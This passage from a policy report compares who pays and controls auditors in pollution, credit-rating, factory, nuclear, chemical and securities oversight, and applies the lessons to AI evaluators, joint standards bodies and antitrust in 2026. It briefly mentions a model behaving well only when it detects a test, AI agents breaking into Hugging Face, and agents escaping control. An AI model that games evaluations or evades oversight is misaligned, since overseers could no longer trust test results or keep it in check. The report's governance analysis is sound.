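There is some weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system. The pollution that its auditors reported had been falling through the first year, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began in the second. The timing suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so something else that changed that season could also explain the jump.

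Towards the end of the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked also began to report more accurately at plants that still chose and paid their auditors. The researchers call this evidence tentative. They think the firms had realised that a re-check could happen at any plant.

This is close to the American arrangement for financial audits, in which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors whom their clients still pay. The Gujarat result gives some reason to think that inspections can improve audits even when the client pays, provided auditors believe they may be inspected. It can't show how large the improvement would be in accounting, where inspectors review files and judgements instead of repeating a measurement. When Congress created the board, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also argued for compulsory rotation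 of auditors, which Congress did not adopt. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

According to MIT News, researchers who studied how Chinese companies report greenhouse gas emissions recommended that governments or international bodies pay the verifiers, at least in the early years. They considered government re-checks essential if companies pay instead. This was policy advice, not a test of the two arrangements.

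Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012. It waited for the court's permission, then introduced the first two in January 2015. By 2019 it had still not started on-site re-checks, and its own officials were examining the auditors' reports. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie, which funded the experiment, suspects that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors held up the rest.

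The regulator therefore runs an untested system without the re-checks that could catch a false reading. Two other Indian states considered the reform but continued to let plants certify themselves. A legislature that set up a fund for AI evaluators could easily leave out re-checks too. Collecting fees and assigning evaluators are administrative tasks, while re-checks take up scarce experts' time and antagonise the evaluators whose mistakes they expose.

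### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to study how charging issuers affects ratings. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

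While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain this, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings. In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or bonds whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a good rating.

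Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same two switches and finds little sign of harm. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that charged investors. When issuer-paid agencies gave the higher ratings, the companies also tended to earn higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that a contract brings the agency and the issuer closer, so the issuer shares more confidential information. If so, S&P's ratings rose because it had learned more about the issuers.

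Both results can be right, because an agency could learn more about its clients in general and still be generous to those who brought in the most money. Jiang and colleagues' finding that only some bonds gained seems to support the conflict-of-interest explanation, but a company with weak credit may also have more good news that outsiders can't see. Later research on ratings gives the conflict-of-interest explanation somewhat more support. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors that rated the same companies. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt, which found that the team that monitored existing ratings judged these investments more accurately than the team that dealt with the business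 side.

If payment improves access to information, banning AI evaluators from taking developers' money could leave them with less of it. The first embedded evaluations offer little evidence of this. By October 2026, METR had fuller access at Anthropic without a fee than Accenture had with one. However, METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and their long relationship may have built the kind of trust that rating agencies and issuers built through a contract.

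Investors who pay for ratings also want particular answers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters lean towards the position of the investor who pays them. The bias was smaller when the rated company's own investors were more sophisticated. Other funders could bias AI evaluators in similar ways. An insurer that has already sold policies covering a model might welcome a reassuring report, while a donor who worries about catastrophe might welcome an alarming one. Publishing the evidence behind their reports would help, provided some readers are expert enough to challenge it.

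### Factories that pay for their own inspection

Clothing brands and other buyers send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and other violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The buyer paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others.

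Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 5.9 on average instead of 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the result. They also controlled for the size of the audit team, whether the visit was unannounced, and the number of previous audits. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews indicated that this decision did not depend on the factory's record. However, payment was not assigned at random, and no second team checked for violations the auditors had missed.

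In these audits, factories that paid usually had little control over the audit. The buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit, and Short and colleagues raise the possibility that a factory chose its own auditor only for the 751 audits that followed a third-party protocol. In Gujarat, plants both chose and paid their auditors, and auditors made up results on a large scale. The contrast suggests that letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than payment alone. That would favour having the developer pay but somebody else select the evaluator. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies measured different things in very different markets.

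Payment was one of several influences on the factory auditors. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, perhaps because returning auditors looked for familiar problems or had become friendly with the managers. Teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each additional course their best-trained member had taken, so four or five courses would roughly offset the effect of payment by the factory. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more.

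The result on returning auditors is modest evidence for rotating AI evaluators, because the 4% difference is small and Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite a three-year limit. If the client chooses each replacement, rotation may only replace one lenient firm with another.

Short and colleagues also cite research that found private auditors were more lax when they faced more competition and when they had lucrative chances to sell the client other services. The finding on competition suggests that a larger market of contracted evaluators would not make each of them stricter, since they may compete to please developers. The finding about selling other services is relevant to Accenture's joint business with Anthropic.

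### Access, time and publication in AI evaluations

Research on AI evaluators in 2025 and 2026 documents the conditions they worked under more than how payment affected their findings. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a developer only permits from those it commissions and pays for. In both cases, the developer largely controls what the evaluator examines and what the public sees.

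Drawing on earlier work, Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have commonly limited evaluators' access to details of their models, withheld information about the models' effects on society, and demanded results within very short periods. They cite Charnock and colleagues on limited access and the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, on short deadlines.

Adan and colleagues summarise the conditions that AEF-1 considers necessary for a credible evaluation:

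- access that lets evaluators put any question to the model, and ideally lets them examine its internal workings;
- enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the findings.

Several evaluations in 2026 did not meet these conditions, including SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra and METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no fee, so refusing a developer's money is not enough to get good terms.

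Adan and colleagues judge independence by whether evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue their work when a new model comes out, and attack a model without risking their access to it. An evaluator could fail all four tests without receiving any money from a developer. Adan and colleagues also cite research which found that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to them losing access, even if nobody censors them.

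The type of support matters too. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the donor can't withdraw it at will. They treat free computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider may be able to cancel them. By this standard, an evaluator that runs on a developer's free credits is less secure than it appears from its accounts, even if it never accepts a fee.

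Adan and colleagues show that authority can be unequal in joint testing by government institutes, even when no developer is paying. In three published exercises involving ten institutes, those that led the work also ran the models. The European Union's AI Office carried out tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, so they may have missed informal influence that an institute's staff would have noticed.

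None of this shows that evaluators paid by developers find fewer dangers than those who aren't. To find out, researchers could copy the Gujarat design by planting a known flaw in a series of models and assigning evaluators at random, with the developer paying half of them and a common fund paying the rest. In Gujarat, the share of false readings fell from about 29% to about 5%. Researchers would need about 35 independent evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an equally large effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If three developers each released a model every two months and each model received one evaluation, this would take about four years. If the share fell only to 17%, they would need about 190 evaluations in each group, which would take more than 20 years.

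### Findings that a second team can check

The studies from other industries apply best to AI where a second team can check whether the first team was right. The table shows how much this ability to check varies.

| What the auditor reports | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|
| Pollution from a plant | Measure it again at the same place within days |
| The chance that a company will default on a bond | Compare many ratings with later defaults |
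| Violations in a factory | Send another team, although conditions may have changed |
| A model's score on an automated test | Run the test again on the same version of the model |
| Whether a model's overall risk is acceptable | Ask other experts to judge the evidence, with no agreed right answer |

Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest measurement in Gujarat cost an auditor only about 26,000 rupees ($520) more than skipping the necessary travel, sampling and laboratory work. Engineering colleges already had the equipment and experience for the re-checks. An automated AI test can be almost as easy to repeat, if the developer keeps the old version of the model available. But repeating a 20-day investigation by four experts would take another 80 working days from an already small workforce.

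Paying auditors for accuracy is even harder to copy. The formula in Gujarat rewarded auditors for matching a second measurement of something real. If a fund paid AI evaluators for matching a second team's opinion about a model's risk, it would encourage them to guess that team's opinion. An evaluator that noticed a danger everyone else missed would lose money by reporting it.

A re-check may also repeat the original mistake. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits in advance, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. Surprise visits made this harder. But an AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well for both the original auditor and the team re-checking the work, even if the developer isn't trying to deceive anyone. Monitoring the model in real use would be a better substitute for a surprise visit than repeating the test.

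Bond ratings are closer to a judgement about a model's risk, because both concern something that may happen. But investors can observe many bonds and eventually count the defaults, while catastrophes caused by AI have so far been too rare to reveal which evaluators are too optimistic. The effect on bond ratings was modest, but leniency towards a paying client might go further without that check on bad predictions.

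Other differences from Gujarat could make AI evaluators stricter. The Gujarat regulator distrusted the audits so much that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, and plants could shop among dozens of firms for a cheap report. A specialist AI evaluator has few competitors, and its reports attract attention from journalists and other researchers. A developer that wants the public to believe a report can't simply hire the cheapest firm.

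Roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, even though the legal penalty was closure. Some were exempt or had closed, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants under the old rules deliberately avoided submitting one. Avoiding evaluation would be easier in a voluntary scheme for AI, because the developers with the most to hide could simply decline. The published reports would then, on average, make the industry look safer than it was.

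## Do jointly owned bodies discipline their owners?

The auditors in Gujarat each depended on the plant that paid them. Companies that jointly own an inspector have at least one reason to want it to be strict, since a disaster at one company can hurt them all. American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and securities dealers have all tried policing themselves, with very different results.

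### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the utilities with nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that they fund and oversee. They had a lot to lose. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) counts 237 orders for American nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancellations, which cost billions of dollars.

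INPO sends each plant a team of evaluators that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team's report is confidential. If the plant's owner doesn't fix a problem, INPO takes it to more senior executives and eventually to the company's board. According to slides hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, companies have replaced executives as a result, and INPO's pressure can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years. Senior industry executives then reviewed it and gave it more authority, although they could have weakened it.

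INPO also shows chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst at a closed session every year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant ranks near the bottom has to sit with peers whose own businesses would be at risk if that plant had an accident.

A poor rating also costs the plant money, because it affects its insurance premium and coverage. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks insurance explains why the utilities accepted INPO. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. He claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. However, Congress introduced these shared payments in 1975, and the utilities set up nothing like INPO until the Three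 Mile Island accident four years later. Devanney argues that the accident made them notice the risk they were already carrying.

INPO's influence also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants and can close them. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company a letter blaming its top managers, and the chairman and the president both left in 1988.

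The NRC and INPO are separate but work closely together. The NRC endorses some of INPO's programmes, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. This avoids duplicated work, but the regulator then relies partly on an organisation run by the companies it regulates.

### How much INPO improved the plants

In the 1980s a typical American nuclear reactor produced about 63% of the electricity it would have produced running at full power all the time. The average has been around 90% or higher for most of this century. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the first detailed account of how the industry changed and credited self-regulation with a surprising success. The title refers to the executives' belief that a disaster at one plant would harm every other company.

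Nobody can compare INPO's members with similar non-members, because every company that ran a commercial nuclear plant joined. Other changes in the same period could also have improved performance. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the improvement of the previous 20 years to INPO, the utilities' own safety culture, a strong NRC, and NRC rules that focus on the biggest risks. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulating electricity markets and combining plants under fewer owners were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly because plants shut down less often and for less time.

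Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant can run longer by postponing repairs. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. INPO probably made American plants safer, but nobody has measured by how much.

Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, two INPO leaders explained their methods to the presidential commission on the disaster, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. The companies instead set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the lobby group.

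### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. For years members assessed their own progress without any outside check.

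King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the government's inventory of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. They adjusted for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The association had not expelled anyone for ignoring the codes, so a company could gain respectability from the programme without following them.

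*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of membership from differences in the kind of company that joins. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of decline.

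The same two economists found that the programme did much better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, members followed only the codes that served their own interests.

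In the mid-2000s the association began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The data in both 2013 studies end in 2001, so they can't show whether certification helped. Companies could no longer simply declare that they had met the codes. But a company with a certified management system may still pollute heavily, and members hire their own certifiers, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

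### The dealers who policed themselves

Responsible Care lacked both real sanctions and a government supervisor. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, had both, but it also failed to control its most powerful members.

NASD owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers made money from the spread, the gap between the price they paid for a share and the higher price they sold it for. At the time, they quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. If every dealer avoided odd eighths, the smallest spread was 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes then lost $250 to the spread instead of $125.

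Two academics, Christie and Schultz, reported in 1994 that dealers had almost entirely avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. The dealers' own regulator had not stopped this, but press coverage did in several leading shares, including Microsoft. Within a day of newspapers covering the finding in late May, dealers in those shares began using odd eighths, and the average spread fell by nearly half.

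In its 1996 report on NASD, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that dealers had followed a pricing convention and that some had harassed competitors who broke it. NASD had failed to act even after learning of the practice. The SEC blamed the dealers' excessive influence over the association, including its disciplinary process. Meanwhile, NASD had energetically enforced rules against small firms whose fast trading cut into the dealers' profits.

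The SEC censured NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards. The SEC was able to reform NASD, but only after years of harm to investors and after outsiders had discovered the problem. Nobody would have the power to order such reforms at the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

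### Shared reputation and shared costs

The three industries differed in several ways that could explain their results. Three cases can't show which difference mattered most.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical manufacturers | Securities dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the others | Yes: an accident threatens every plant | For disasters, but much less for routine pollution | Hardly: most dealers gained from wide spreads |
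| Credible threat from government | The NRC can close a plant | Congress could tighten the law, but no agency supervised the programme | The SEC could punish NASD, but acted late |
| Sanctions | Rankings, warnings to boards, dearer insurance | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Fines and expulsion, which NASD used unevenly |
| Few and similar members | A few dozen utilities with similar plants | More than 100 companies with varied products | Thousands of firms of very different sizes |

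Legislators and the public judge frontier AI developers as a group. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, demands for stricter controls soon extended to every developer. Customers are more likely to judge each developer separately. A hospital that stops trusting one company's model can buy a rival's within days, so an accident at one developer may bring the others new business. When American utilities founded INPO in 1979, most were local monopolies and could not take each other's customers. Competition need not destroy a jointly owned body, since INPO survived the deregulation of many electricity markets, but by then the utilities had worked together for almost 20 years.

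A law could make developers share more of the cost of accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. Suppose each of five developers had to pay up to $1 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them. If one had a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe in a given year, each of the other four would face an expected cost of up to $20 million that year. Together, those four should be willing to spend up to $80 million a year to remove the danger, so they would have a reason to want a strict inspector. Without such a law, they lose much less from a rival's carelessness.

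NASD's record suggests a limit to this reasoning. Its members shared an interest in wide spreads, which cost investors money. AI developers might share an interest in short tests, narrow definitions of a serious incident, or silence about how their products affect jobs. A jointly owned body will probably be strictest about dangers that could ruin its members, such as an AI agent escaping control, and weakest where they all profit from leniency.

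### Threats, sanctions and similar members

The US government poses a real but unpredictable threat to developers. It froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, yet no agency has standing authority to inspect developers and close their operations, as the NRC does with nuclear plants. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September leaves open whether its voluntary steps will become law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The Justice Department's December guidance on companies' use of AI creates no new legal obligations, and the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Developers therefore have some reason to fear legislation after another serious incident, but less reason to fear inspections in the near future.

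A joint AI body could copy some of INPO's sanctions without any new law. It could show chief executives a confidential ranking of their companies and take unresolved problems to the independent board committees that the accord calls for. Insurers could use the rankings when setting premiums. But confidential rankings would not help a hospital choosing between two models, and they would prevent outsiders from noticing a failure the way Christie and Schultz did. The body could let companies speak frankly to its inspectors and still publish the overall results.

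There are few enough leading developers for the same executives to meet regularly. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the United States had at least five frontier laboratories and that every week one overtook another on some benchmark, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was praising the competition, but it also creates a difficulty for a joint body, because a company that delays a launch by a few weeks can lose its lead. A small number of companies doesn't necessarily favour self-regulation either. In the nine auditing regimes that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies tended to be more involved where a few companies dominated the market.

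The developers also disagree on whom to work with. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed an international pledge that included some independent testing, while Google and Meta did not. Google is nevertheless planning a standards body with two of the signatories. Cohere, whose head called the big American developers a cartel, signed the pledge alongside two of them. Smaller developers may be willing to accept common safety rules if they have some say in writing them.

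### Developers of open models

Developers differ most over open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can monitor a private model for misuse, change its safeguards or withdraw it, but it cannot reliably do any of these things with the copies of an open model that other people hold.

Suppose a joint body required every developer to be able to switch off a frontier model within an hour. The rule might prevent serious harm, because a company could stop a dangerous model before it spread. It would also exclude every open model, however well its developer had tested it, and so protect the sales of companies that keep their models closed. A body controlled by those companies would have trouble persuading others that safety was its only motive. A fairer rule might require developers to keep a particular danger below a stated level and let each show how it had done so. Open developers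 could, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data and prove that users could not easily restore the dangerous capability. If no open developer could meet the standard for some danger, open models would still be excluded, but the reason would be public.

The membership rules of the planned Standards Authority were still undecided in September. 李 reports that some people feared the authority would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers in particular would find it hard to help write the standards.

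INPO faces a similar problem with newcomers. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place said that some companies designing new reactors, many of them makers of very small reactors, had had little contact with INPO. INPO has set up a committee to hear what newcomers need and how it might change its practices to support them. It has a practical reason to listen, since a serious event at a new company's plant would cause trouble for established companies. An AI body would have the same reason to listen to open developers, but its founders would also gain from keeping them out.

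### A rival's boiler part

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982, shows how a few insiders can use a respected standards body against a competitor. The society (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers that most American states have adopted into law. One section required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a smaller company, sold one with a time delay and won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller in 1971.

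A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that section of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, and together they planned a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device might not cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply, which was on ASME's stationery, to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

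Hydrolevel sued for damages under antitrust law. ASME argued that it had never approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. The court held it liable anyway, by six votes to three, because the volunteers had appeared to act with its authority. It reasoned that ASME was in the best position to stop people from misusing its name, and that the threat of damages would give it a reason to do so. A jury had awarded Hydrolevel $3.3 million, which antitrust law triples, but an appeals court ordered a new calculation of damages.

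A joint AI body would be at greater risk of misuse than ASME was, because only a few companies might control it, and all of them compete with the developers it judges. An employee of one founding company could chair the committee that interprets a rule on monitoring, and answer a customer's question in a way that made every open model look non-compliant. To prevent this, the body could bar member companies' employees from rulings that affect a rival's product, publish each question with its answer, and let the affected company appeal to people outside the industry. These precautions would also help convince smaller developers that the standards were fair.

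Contracted auditors carry less of this risk because an agreement between one developer and one evaluator is not an agreement between competitors. Some risk remains if the same evaluator works for several developers. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had supplied private data on prices and occupancy to the same software company, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The court found it plausible that the hotels had used the software to coordinate room rates. An evaluator that knew three developers' launch dates could similarly help them coordinate if it passed the dates on.

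### What antitrust law allows

American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harms and benefits to competition. Safety does not automatically count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason to doubt that agencies may excuse a loss of competition on safety grounds.

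Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could discourage joint testing, pooled resources and information sharing even when they would make AI safer. There is some sign of this in an April 2026 report, cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum about attempts to copy their models but were unsure how much they could lawfully share.

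*AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, rates exchanges about specific threats, flaws in models, incident reports and defensive techniques as the safest. It rates discussions of release dates, investment in training, technical standards or the pace of progress as riskier. A minimum testing time, the most useful rule a joint body could set, could therefore be among the most open to antitrust challenge. It would delay some members' launches, and a court might ask whether it was a safety standard or an agreement to delay competition. The members could reduce the risk by basing the minimum on published evidence from evaluators and letting each company decide for itself when to launch after the tests.

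The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to joint research and to standards bodies. Courts apply the rule of reason, and groups that notify the government can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as only partial for companies that agree to slow down development.

### What US authorities said in 2026

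In February the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, asked the public whether competitors needed new guidance on working together (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*). In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but did not want companies to break the law by sharing information or collaborating (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

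On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together and for the government to issue "a narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety discussions. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Also on 15 September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

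Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. On 17 September he said the department was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He added that any frontier laboratory with a concern could have a meeting, though none had yet asked for one. The existing guidance, from 2014, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break antitrust law, but it did not cover agreements about when to release a product. By October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

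A narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempted theft by Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. This would help a joint body warn its members of danger, but the bill's reported terms do not mention agreements on minimum testing times or release dates.

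The White House Accord may have reassured the companies somewhat. It provides for them to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", and the Center for AI Safety suggested that this could work in practice like the waiver Amodei wanted. However, a voluntary accord cannot change a statute. Federal officials might be reluctant to sue over meetings the president had encouraged, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

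On 18 September four people who pay for AI services brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. Much of their case rests on Amodei's essay and the other executives' public support for it. Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but minutes of a joint body's meeting on release dates could be much stronger evidence.

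Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they describe. The founders of the Standards Authority could request one before adopting any rules. A favourable letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, though a court might find its reasoning persuasive.

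## What happens when evaluator and developer disagree

Even if antitrust authorities let developers agree on common rules, someone will have to apply those rules to a developer that objects. A contracted auditor has the same difficulty when a client rejects its findings. The two sides can disagree about four things:

- access, when the evaluator asks for a document and the developer refuses to hand it over;
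- method, when the developer calls a test unrealistic or badly scored;
- meaning, when both accept a result but only one thinks it makes the model too dangerous to release;
- publication, when the evaluator wants the public to read something that the developer wants to remove.

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusion can shift the dispute by attacking the test behind it or calling the supporting evidence a trade secret. If the evaluator has final say over its conclusions but the developer decides what is confidential, readers may get a conclusion without the reasons for it.

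The table shows who would normally decide. The reported plans for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI do not cover disputes, so the third column describes what a jointly owned body could do if its members agreed.

| Dispute over | Contracted auditor | Jointly owned body | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer, except where the contract obliges it to share something | The body, though a member can refuse and accept the penalty | The authority, if the law lets it demand records |
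| Method | The evaluator, within the time and access it has | The body's technical staff or a committee | The authority or the evaluator it appoints, under published standards |
| Meaning | Each side for itself; the developer decides whether to act | The board, or a panel that the board appoints | The authority, subject to appeal |
| Publication | The evaluator, apart from what the developer may redact | The board, under the membership rules | The authority, within the limits of secrecy laws |

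An evaluator could sue a developer that broke a contractual promise of access, but the model would probably be on sale long before a court ruled. If the contract doesn't guarantee access, the developer has the right to refuse it.

### Access to documents and staff at OpenAI

OpenAI kept many decisions about access for itself in its agreements of November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves each member of an evaluator's team and chooses which employees the team may interview. It can also withhold information from Apollo Research by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo may find it hard to challenge such a reason without seeing the information.

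Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on the approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers notice what they are missing. She also objected that no evaluator can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

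METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI agreed only to an assessment of one large training run, which it acknowledged was narrower. The two have yet to agree on the scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. If they can't, the assessment will not happen, and METR will lose its access while OpenAI loses very little.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a more useful term from Apollo's announcement. Apollo cannot publish a finding based on what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know that a dispute existed. But Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and OpenAI may be able to guess who said it.

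### The three dismissals

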